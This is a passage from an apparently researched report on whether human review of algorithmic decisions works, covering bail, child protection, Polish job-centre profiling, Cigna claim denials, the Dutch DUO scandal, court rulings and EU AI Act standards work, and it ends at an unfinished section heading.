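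The lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Albright links this to some judges following the recommendations more closely than others. Such a gap can open even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with the same score, and both grant lenient bail to half of them. Four-fifths of the first judge's defendants are white, and four-fifths of the second judge's are Black. A new recommendation leads the first judge to grant lenient bail to 70%, while the second ignores it. Overall, 66% of white defendants now get lenient bail, compared with 54% of Black defendants.

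A judge may also follow the advice for white defendants and override it for Black ones. Training against prejudice might help with such a judge, but it would not reduce the gap between the two judges in the example. Because the remedies differ, an agency needs to break down its overrides by reviewer as well as by group.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how good the overrides were in one US city's bail decisions, and developed methods that account for selective labels. Studies of this type typically rely on cases being assigned to judges largely by chance. Because some judges release more people than others, the outcomes of defendants whom only lenient judges release help fill in the outcomes missing from stricter judges' records.

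Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An average across the whole court would not have shown this, just as an average would not show the few passport officers who never accept a false photo.

These findings do not necessarily conflict with those from Dane County, because the Dane County researchers compared all of the judge's decisions with a harsh and weakly predictive score, whereas Angelova and colleagues examined the results when judges departed from a different algorithm. Researchers who measure only misconduct before trial may also count a humane override, such as releasing a defendant who cares for small children, as a mistake.

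One explanation for poor overrides is judges' incentives. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges were responding to greater public scrutiny, which made detention the safer choice for them, and had not become better at telling who was dangerous.

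### Call screeners in Allegheny County

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports possible child abuse or neglect by phone, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The county's risk tool combines hundreds of items from public records into one score. The county introduced it to help when the call leaves the risk unclear, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Screeners have the call and the records as well as the score, but county guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores.

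The tool miscalculated some of the inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, which provided an accidental test of oversight. Screeners could look up the correct records and take them into account, according to a summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. They also sent investigators to some families with low scores because of what they knew from experience or other sources.

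The miscalculated scores resemble planted faults because the researchers could work out what the tool should have shown. The study is good evidence that people with access to the original records can resist a faulty output. It is weaker evidence that the children were safer as a result, since a correctly calculated score doesn't necessarily indicate the correct decision.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) uses the same result to criticize the tool for complicating the work and leaving screeners to correct its bias. Both interpretations can be right, because screeners can improve on the tool's recommendations even if the county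 would have done as well without it.

Grimon and Mills report that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) and Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024) found smaller racial disparities in child protection interventions when workers had algorithmic support. The effects on children's welfare were less clear. Both studies used something close to a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the agency could have contributed to these results.

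Researchers can also disagree about what the tool would have decided "alone", because it produces only a score. They have to choose the score above which every family is investigated, and a different cut-off can change the racial gap. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were fairer, since that depends on the fairness measure and on how many children in each group needed help.

### The Colorado trial

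A randomised trial in a large Colorado county measured what happened to the children. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to a group whose risk scores child protection workers could see or one whose scores stayed hidden. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and had to agree on whether to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's history and did not use the new allegation.

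An agency's own files are a poor measure of whether children are safe, because the agency's decisions affect what gets recorded. Grimon and Mills instead used statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. The table shows the change in the average number of hospital visits when workers could see the score. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

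| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six outcomes improved, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The data on injuries are compatible with anything from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. An index combining the six outcomes shows a small improvement that is just significant (p = 0.046), but the researchers had registered only the outcomes in advance, not a way of combining them. They also found no significant change in new reports or in removals of children from their homes. The trial is encouraging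 evidence of a benefit, but less certain than the 21% figure alone suggests.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by summarising the family's history, which let workers concentrate on what was new in the report. With the score, workers investigated about the same share of children as before, roughly 30%, and did not pick more children with high scores. But investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited, and the teams' notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often.

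The evidence on disparities is weaker. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at that risk level, but the rates were similar when the score was used. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Gaps in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income appeared to shrink by 50–80%, but the reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which the researchers traced to a software problem and corrected.

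As in Dane County, the random comparison tests the effect of the score, not the effect of human oversight. The law did not allow a comparison group in which the algorithm decided alone. For example, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm.

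Children did slightly better when workers had the score than they would have if the algorithm had decided alone, but the difference could easily be chance. Relying on the algorithm alone would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score, apparently without protecting them any better. Human review probably spared some of these families an unnecessary investigation, but the trial gives no firm evidence that it prevented injuries that would have occurred under the algorithm alone.

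Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier trial of a similar tool, but it can't confirm the health results because COVID-19 disrupted it and it was too small to detect such effects. The Colorado study is also part of a wider research programme co-led by the tool's developer, which is another reason for an unconnected team to repeat it.

### Why overrides helped in some places

The child protection workers had information that the score left out. In Colorado they had the new allegation, and in Allegheny they could also check the records behind a score that looked wrong. They knew roughly what the score was based on, so they could tell when they had something to add. Grimon and Mills describe this as a deliberate design choice and suggest that giving an algorithm more data is not always better when a person makes the final decision.

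Bail judges may have extra information too, but it is often less useful. In Dane County, the judge held a live hearing with lawyers. In Utah, the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest, typically a paragraph or two, and heard nothing from the defendant. This might help explain why the Utah judges were much harsher than the score, although the counties differ in many other ways. A defendant's manner in court may also make a judge more confident but no more accurate.

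Courts and child protection agencies also differ in the feedback their decision-makers can get. A judge who releases someone dangerous may read about it in the newspaper, but one who detains a harmless person never finds out. Selective labels are therefore a problem for reviewers as well as researchers, because they keep judges from learning from one kind of mistake and push them towards caution. In child protection, both kinds of mistake can be discovered, since an investigator may find nothing wrong, or a child whose family nobody visited may be hospitalised. The agency still has to pass that information back to the people who made the decision.

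The Colorado workers also made decisions in teams, which may have made cases less likely to be decided by one person's prejudice or fear of blame. Larger teams improved more on some measures of fairness, though the researchers did not assign team sizes at random.

None of the studies varied these conditions one at a time, so the explanations remain plausible guesses. An agency can still use them to decide what to check before it relies on overrides, starting with whether its reviewers have relevant information that the system lacks. Reviewers may have less of this advantage over newer systems. The Colorado tool could not use the text of a new allegation, but a current language model could read it along with the rest of the file.

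### Rights that outcome data leave out

Rearrests and hospital visits are weak evidence of whether an authority respected someone's rights. For example, people have an interest in knowing the reasons for a decision, and the Colorado workers could not fully provide them. They knew what kinds of data went into the score, but the tool did not show why a particular child's score was high. An agreement between the developers and the county also kept secret which of the several hundred possible factors the final model used.

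The data also leave out harm to dignity. The Intercept (2020) quotes a defendant whose risk assessment helped keep him in jail: "I felt like I was being convicted before even being convicted." A study that counts only missed hearings and new arrests would record no harm to him if the prediction was right. The Colorado trial counted investigations but did not measure what it was like for a family to have an official question their children.

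The studies also don't measure whether people had an effective remedy. In Utah, a later hearing could change the judge's first decision, but a defendant who won that hearing had already waited for it in jail. Many families in Colorado never learned that anyone had reported them, so they couldn't correct a false report. If the agency decided not to investigate, it usually kept the report, which could raise the child's score the next time someone called.

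## Case records, regulators' inspections and court rulings

Few public bodies run a trial like the one in Colorado, but every system in use leaves records. The software may log who opened a file, for how long, and whether they changed the recommendation. Reviewers may write down their reasons, and some of the people affected will appeal. Regulators and courts usually have to judge human review from these records, which come from people doing their normal job under normal pressure rather than from a laboratory. But the organisation under suspicion often produces the records, and nobody designed them to measure whether review protects anyone.

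### What the records can suggest

| Record | What it can suggest | How it can mislead | How an organisation can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether reviewers use their power to disagree | A rate near zero fits an accurate system as well as an inattentive reviewer | Set a quota of overrides |
| Time per file | Whether the reviewer had time to read it | An open file is not necessarily one that someone is reading | Block approval until a minimum time has passed |
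| Written reasons | Whether the reviewer considered the person's circumstances | A reviewer can justify a decision afterwards without having read the file | Supply stock phrases or let software write the reasons |
| Appeals and reversals | Which mistakes got past the reviewer | Many people with good cases never appeal | Make appeals slow, or settle strong cases before a ruling |

These records are more useful for exposing empty review than for proving that review works. If a caseworker confirms a 12-page refusal two seconds after opening it, the caseworker didn't read it. If the file stays open for ten minutes, the caseworker may have studied it or been doing something else. An identical sentence in 300 files suggests that nobody considered the individuals, but varied wording is weak evidence that somebody did, because a language model can now write it.

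In an appeal, someone else rechecks the decision, but counting successful appeals can give a misleading measure of error because not everyone who is wrongly refused appeals. Suppose the benefits agency wrongly refuses 100 native-born and 100 foreign-born claimants. Forty of the native-born claimants appeal, but only ten of the foreign-born claimants do, perhaps because fewer of them know that they can. All 50 win. The agency's statistics then show four times as many mistakes against native-born claimants, although the true numbers are equal, and omit the 150 people who did not appeal.

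Records from Poland, the US and the Netherlands show how human review works in practice. The Polish and Dutch systems used simple scoring rules, not AI, and the American company says its tool is not AI either. But the reviewers were in much the same position as someone who checks an AI output.

### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. The sorting software used the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The second profile gave access to the widest range of help. About a third of people were assigned the third profile, and most job centres had almost no help to offer them.

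Counsellors, the employment advisers in the EDPS's example, had formal authority to change the profile the software proposed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that they did so in 0.58% of cases. (Later research puts the share higher, but still below 4%.) Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. A survey that asked staff only whether they had ever overridden the system would have made overrides seem much more common than they were.

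Counsellors had practical reasons not to disagree with the computer. They had to justify each change in writing, which took time, and the ministry could check every change. The software displayed a warning that it registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Agreeing with the computer required no written reasons. An agency that wants written reasons as evidence could avoid this incentive to agree by requiring them for a random sample of decisions, whether or not the reviewer changed the result.

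Counsellors were also short of time. In December 2014, the average interview took 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on this kind of oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training counsellors not to defer to the computer would have addressed only some of these influences.

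The override rate also understates the counsellors' influence, because they could shape the result before the software calculated it, and a log of overrides would not record this as human intervention. They asked open questions but had to tick fixed answers, which the unemployed person could not see. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address, and poor "self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

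The 0.58% also doesn't measure how many people got the wrong profile. The ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, partly to divide up scarce funds. It had not measured what each person needed, so there were no correct profiles to check the counsellors' decisions against. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system could lead to discrimination. AlgorithmWatch reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be put in the third profile. Counsellors changed less than 1% of profiles, so they can't have corrected much of this by overriding the system, though they may have reduced or worsened it through the answers they ticked.

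The system ended for a different reason. Poland's Ombudsman challenged it, and the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) ruled on the challenge in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018). The Tribunal held that the law did not have to give people a separate appeal against their profile. But it struck down the provision that let a ministerial regulation, instead of an act of parliament, determine which personal data the profiling used. The government abolished profiling in 2019. Its bill, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, still described the counsellor as taking the final decision. The Tribunal had not needed to decide whether that was true in practice.

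### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had signed off denials of payment in batches without opening patients' files. A system called PxDx flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not cover for the diagnosis listed. According to internal documents ProPublica obtained, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

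Cigna disputed the reporting. It said the tool does not use AI and checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures so that the company can pay doctors faster. It also said that the check happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that patients and doctors can resubmit a claim or appeal.

If Cigna is right about the timing, the harm is an unexpected bill rather than an untreated illness. That affects how serious the harm is, but it doesn't explain how a doctor could review a claim in an average of 1.2 seconds. That average is strong evidence that the doctors used no medical judgement on most of these claims, but much weaker evidence of how many denials were wrong. If the codes didn't match Cigna's published rules, a doctor who spent ten minutes on a claim might have denied it too. Finding out would require a full review of a random sample of the denied claims.

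Patients brought a class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage, a US court assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would break the law. The ruling therefore doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did, which the patients would still have to prove.

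### DUO's risk profile and home visits

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. The profile gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents scored higher. DUO's staff then worked through each region's list in order of score and chose whom to check, and inspectors visited those students at home.

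Staff did not simply follow the profile's ratings. In 2014, the profile rated 42,800 students as high risk, and staff selected only 2,400 of them, partly because DUO could not visit everyone. Staff also selected several hundred students rated as low risk.

A reader of any single file would have seen no sign of ethnic discrimination. The file might have shown a 19-year-old vocational student registered 800 metres from his parents, and a visit would have seemed reasonable. DUO did not record students' origins, so the early investigations had to rely on surnames and estimates, as Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports. In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands matched DUO's lists with its own data on where students and their parents were born. It released only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, so DUO learned nothing about individuals.

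The table shows the 2014 findings from these totals, using figures from *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit. A student has a "non-European migration background" if the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

| Step | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| All who received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
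| Profile rated them high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Staff selected them for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| DUO cleared them after a visit | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| DUO found a breach after a visit | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The profile created a disparity because two of its three criteria were proxies for a non-European migration background. For example, more than 40% of students who lived within a kilometre of their parents had such a background, compared with about 11% of those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. Age, the third criterion, slightly reduced the disparity because students with a non-European migration background were older on average. Staff then made the disparity much larger. Among high-risk students, they selected about 11.5% of those with a non-European migration background and 2.3% of the rest. The pattern was similar in 2019, when students with a non-European migration background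 made up 37.7% of high-risk students and 69.1% of those whom staff selected.

This comparison of the profile with and without staff selection is imperfect, because a computer picking students strictly by score would have started at the top of the list, where the share may have been higher than 36%. But the gap among students with similar ratings was so wide that staff selection almost certainly added to it.

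Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, though it did not investigate how the bias arose. DUO's instructions are a likely cause. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) explains that staff considered fraud less likely in student houses, where students with a migration background were less likely to live. The accounting firm PwC, which investigated for the education ministry, also concluded that staff would carry out more checks in areas with relatively many immigrants (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Both practices could look like sensible use of local knowledge.

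DUO could have cited its own results in its defence. According to Algorithm Audit, DUO found a breach after about 60% of visits to students with a non-European migration background, compared with 17% of visits to other students. Someone who judges fairness by precision might conclude that DUO had visited the other students on weaker evidence.

The two percentages are not enough to support that conclusion, because they depend on whom staff chose within each group and on how inspectors interpreted what they found. Algorithm Audit could not examine those interpretations. It also could not tell whether students with a migration background broke the rules more often, because the only random sample was too small. These students were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that uncovered nothing. The agency also needed a justification for its criteria, and a spokesperson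 for the education minister told NL Times that the government had not provided a solid one.

DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, so an auditor who looked only at success rates would have found nothing wrong. But the share of objecting students who had a non-European migration background, 85.2% in 2014, was a useful warning. According to Algorithm Audit's first study, lawyers later told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had helped had a migration background.

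Some people noticed the unequal treatment before the scandal broke, although Holstege and colleagues write that it went unnoticed for more than ten years. In DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023), lawyers from court cases in 2021 and 2022 say they warned DUO directly. One student discovered that DUO had sent its accusing email to 29 others as well, most of them from ethnic minorities. This gave him something close to a list of the people accused, which he could not have got from an individual case file.

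Holstege and colleagues tested a tool that might have helped DUO find the problem without data on students' origin. It divides students into clusters by how often the profile rated them as high risk. The profile gave that rating to 50% of students in one cluster, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. An estimated 41% of students in the first cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others. But the tool sorted students by the same three characteristics that the profile used, so the clusters partly reproduced the profile's own rules, and someone still had to suspect a link with migration. The test also covered the profile's ratings and not the choices of staff, so DUO would have had to run the tool again on those choices to find the larger effect.

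The minister apologised in 2024, and the government set aside €61 million for compensation. The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. In 2026, a Dutch state commission advised public bodies to stop using data-driven profiling altogether, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. Ending profiling would not remove the instructions and habits that shaped the staff's choices.

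### What UK employers call decision support

Most organisations have never had to open their records in this way, so regulators often start with what the organisations report. In March 2026, the UK's ICO published findings on automated recruitment from more than 30 employers. The law blog Inside Privacy explains that the employers took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, so this was not strictly an inspection.

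Many of the employers said their tools supported human decisions. The ICO concluded that there was often no meaningful human involvement, and that the tools were making decisions with significant effects on candidates. According to an article on the legal site Chambers, such employers can either accept that they make automated decisions and provide the legal safeguards, or redesign the process so that a person plays a genuine part in each decision.

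As with FRA's interviews, the employers were volunteers, and there were too few of them to give a reliable rate. In addition, the ICO classified processes rather than counting wrongly rejected candidates.

Larger surveys are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment for its new guidance, cites government research on organisations that have adopted AI. Of these, 84% report checking AI outputs, 67% report significant checking and 2% report no oversight. The ICO cites these figures as evidence that practice varies widely.

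The same document reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10% of large firms. It suggests the figure is low partly because many systems "retain a level of human involvement". The recruitment findings cast doubt on that explanation. If employers routinely mistake automated decisions for decision support, they will also leave them out when they answer a survey. The 84% figure has the same weakness, since a doctor who approves a batch of denials at 1.2 seconds each could also report checking the outputs.

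### How courts test a claim of human involvement

A court can require more than a nominal human review. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made these decisions and that Article 22 of the GDPR therefore applied. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted that argument in 2021.

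The Court of Appeal, however, held that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not made clear the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. In the Ola case, the court likewise found that the company made automated decisions about drivers, for instance when its system deducted money from their earnings.

The drivers could not see how the Kraków team worked, so Uber had to support its account with evidence. This fits the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies. If the drivers had needed to prove that the reviewers were unqualified, they would probably have lost, because only Uber had the personnel files.

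The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a different arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score that it had not calculated. The score therefore does not necessarily fall outside Article 22 just because a bank employee signs off on the decision.

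Case records can help show that a bank draws strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice relied on this finding. Close agreement between scores and decisions doesn't prove reliance by itself, but this matters less for the legal question, because the Court was concerned with how far the score determined the outcome, not with whether the score was right.

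In 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and result of an automated decision. This can give claimants some of the evidence they lack. But the right covers only automated decisions, so an organisation that says a person decided may still resist giving an explanation. The claimant may then have to dispute that a person decided before she can find out how the system treated her.

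A Dutch court took another approach to DUO on 29 October 2024, ruling that evidence from a control process that indirectly discriminates is invalid, according to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. This remedy applies whether a person or a machine chose the student, so it can protect students even if the human involvement was genuine, but only after an inspector has visited their home.

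### Why empty review doesn't prove the value of full review

When a court finds that review was a formality, it follows that the existing review had no effect. In the notation used earlier, a reviewer who changes nothing leaves *H*(1) equal to *H*(0). The finding doesn't show that proper review would have prevented the harm, because nobody carried out a better review and the harm that would have remained under one is unknown.

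In the Uber case, the court had to decide whether the company had made automated decisions and what information it owed the drivers. It did not need to establish how many of the fraud accusations were true. If qualified reviewers had spent an hour on each case, they might have cleared several drivers, or they might have confirmed every deactivation with better reasons. Either way, the procedure would have been fairer, which is valuable in itself, but only the drivers who were cleared would have kept their accounts.

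DUO's staff would probably have done much better than Uber's team on the Amsterdam court's test. They had the authority to choose, departed from the profile thousands of times, and determined who received a visit. The share of students with a non-European migration background rose from 36% to 63% during this selection by staff.

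## Who may decide what counts as fair

DUO's staff could have defended their selection by pointing to the breaches their visits uncovered, and students with a migration background could have pointed to the visits that found nothing. Both sides would have had their figures right. More data could show how many extra breaches each extra visit finds, but it can't show how many fruitless visits are justified to find one breach.

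People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about which standard to test reviewers against, so we also need to ask who has the right to choose it.

### Personal views or a fixed rule

Suppose the caseworker who overrode 60 refusals based on gaps in address history has a colleague who confirms every such refusal. If the agency assigns files at random, a claimant's income depends on which of them reviews her file. Neither caseworker is careless, and each has a defensible view, but two people with identical claims can get opposite decisions.

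The agency can prevent this by setting a standard in advance and scoring its reviewers against it. But someone has to choose the standard, and claimants who lose under it can fairly ask who gave that person the authority. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act contains no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable, which leaves the decision to the people who develop and use AI systems.

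A fixed standard can also exclude empathy, which Corrêa and colleagues argue is partly how human oversight serves fairness. In their example, a teacher learns that a failing student is caring for siblings at home and extends the deadlines. A rule that treated all late work alike would forbid the extension. The benefits agency could leave room for such judgement by fixing only the principle, for instance that nobody loses a benefit over a gap in their address history that they can explain. Caseworkers would then all have to consider a claimant's explanation, though they would still disagree about whether it was convincing.

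### Three tests of legitimacy

Legitimacy is the quality that gives people affected by a standard reason to accept it, even if they would have chosen another. Political scientists, among them Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, look for it in the input to a decision, in the process and in the output. For a fairness standard, that means asking:

- who took part, and whether they included the people who will live with the standard or representatives of those people
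- how the decision was made, including whether it was public, whether the decision-makers gave reasons, and whether anyone could challenge it
- whether the results are acceptable, especially to those who come off worst.

A standard can be chosen through a fair process and still protect people badly, or the reverse. A few experts meeting in private might choose a measure that protects everyone, while an open vote might produce one that sacrifices a minority. Fundamental rights exist partly to prevent such sacrifices, so no vote could authorise an agency to add points to a claimant's risk score because of her ethnic origin. The dispute is about the choices the law leaves open.

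### How a committee writes technical standards

Much of the detail of the AI Act will come from harmonised standards, which are European technical standards made at the European Commission's request. Those who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The committee's members are organisations from more than 20 countries, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU.

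The committee's experts draft a text and circulate it for a "public enquiry". National standards bodies then have 12 weeks to vote and comment, as Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Another 17 organisations with partner or liaison status can send comments, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. A second, formal vote normally follows. The presumption of compliance begins when the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

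Only one AI Act standard, on quality management, has been cited. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standards on bias and human oversight are still drafts. JTC 21 has other documents on bias and data quality, but *Standardised bias?*, an article on European standards bodies, notes that these are technical recommendations, not standards. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, counted 35 JTC 21 documents under development in July.

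The German enquiry on the human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, closed on 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from DIN, Germany's standards institute. DIN's contents list for the draft includes sections on testing for automation bias, on overload, and on keeping the people who verify biometric matches independent of each other. Earlier evidence suggests that all of these matter. But none of the headings mentions fairness or discrimination, so a reviewer who wants to know what counts as an unfair output will probably have to look elsewhere.

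The bias draft, prEN 18283, went out for public comment in October. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that it would require a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the Charter, then choose and justify a fairness measure for each risk. The provider would also have to set its error tolerances before testing, which makes it harder to pick a threshold because the system passes it. The provider would record all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft states that a system can't do well on every measure at once.

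Lawmakers left the choice of what counts as fair to the standards, and the draft standard leaves it to the company that makes the system. Most providers of Annex III systems will also assess their own compliance. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the bias draft, says the draft's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" but does not mention bias unwanted by claimants.

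The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. Human review takes place between the output and the outcome, so a test of outputs alone would have missed that staff at DUO made the disparity much larger.

### Whether industry decides too much

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, even though standards bodies have little experience with fundamental rights and it is hard for civil society groups to take part effectively. Few organisations of benefit claimants can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, as a large company can.

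In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe three ways a standards body can handle a question of values. It can answer the question itself, but it lacks a democratic mandate to do so. It can record whatever consensus already exists, which postpones the harder decisions until a developer or user has to make them. They prefer the third option, in which standards require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with legitimate authority over a particular use can decide using that information.

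The bias draft includes the testing and documentation but not the public reporting. Napolitano writes that only providers and authorities see the bias profile, and that people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose. A city that buys a welfare system could require disclosure of the profile in its contract, but a claimant has no way to require it.

The committee's own work is hard to follow from outside. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission’s lack of transparency* reports that the standards bodies do not have to publish the minutes of their meetings with the Commission. A civil society organisation complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for the process or its outcomes. The Ombudsman wrote in her opening letter that this position seemed difficult to reconcile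 with recent case law. The EU Court of Justice had held in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. On 27 November 2026, her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission to improve transparency.

Teodorescu and colleagues favour standardisation because standards bodies can work quickly and build international agreement. Other defenders would point out that harmonised standards are voluntary, that a system which meets one can still break discrimination law, and that the public can comment on every draft. BSI, the British standards body, lets people read and comment on the human oversight draft online, although DIN, its German counterpart, charges at least €105.20 for a copy.

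The reply about public comment has become weaker. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that key AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive, leaving JTC 21 to deal with the comments in the next version. An equality body could therefore persuade the whole committee that the bias standard has a serious flaw and still see the flawed version published first. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the organisations also asked JTC 21 to finish texts in small groups of "already active experts". This favours those who could already afford to take part. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary. Delay also causes problems, because without a standard every provider interprets the Act alone.

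### Courts and equality bodies

Unlike a technical committee, a court has the legal authority to decide what counts as discrimination. Judges also have to hear both sides and publish their reasons. Equality bodies also have a legal mandate, though many of their rulings, including those of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, are not binding.

Napolitano's main example is Facebook's job advertising. The campaign group Global Witness placed job ads in France without targeting either sex. Facebook's algorithm showed the preschool teacher ads to women 93% of the time and the mechanic ads to women 6% of the time. The Dutch institute ruled in February 2025 that the system discriminated, and the French equality regulator agreed in October. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling. It had argued that its algorithms look for the people most interested in an ad, much as a sports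 brand advertises in a sports magazine. Meta's argument is also a view of what is fair, and a public body with a mandate on discrimination considered it and gave reasons for rejecting it.

Neither ruling would exist if Global Witness had not investigated. The SCHUFA case reached the EU's highest court only because one woman challenged a refusal of credit. People rarely complain about treatment they can't see, and even a successful case takes years. The Dutch court ruled on DUO's evidence twelve years after the agency started using its profile.

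Courts also decide one dispute at a time. Their rulings limit what an agency may do, but often leave several lawful measures to choose from. A caseworker who must decide today whether an address gap justifies a refusal can't wait for a judgment, so someone inside the agency needs an interim answer.

### Panels of experts

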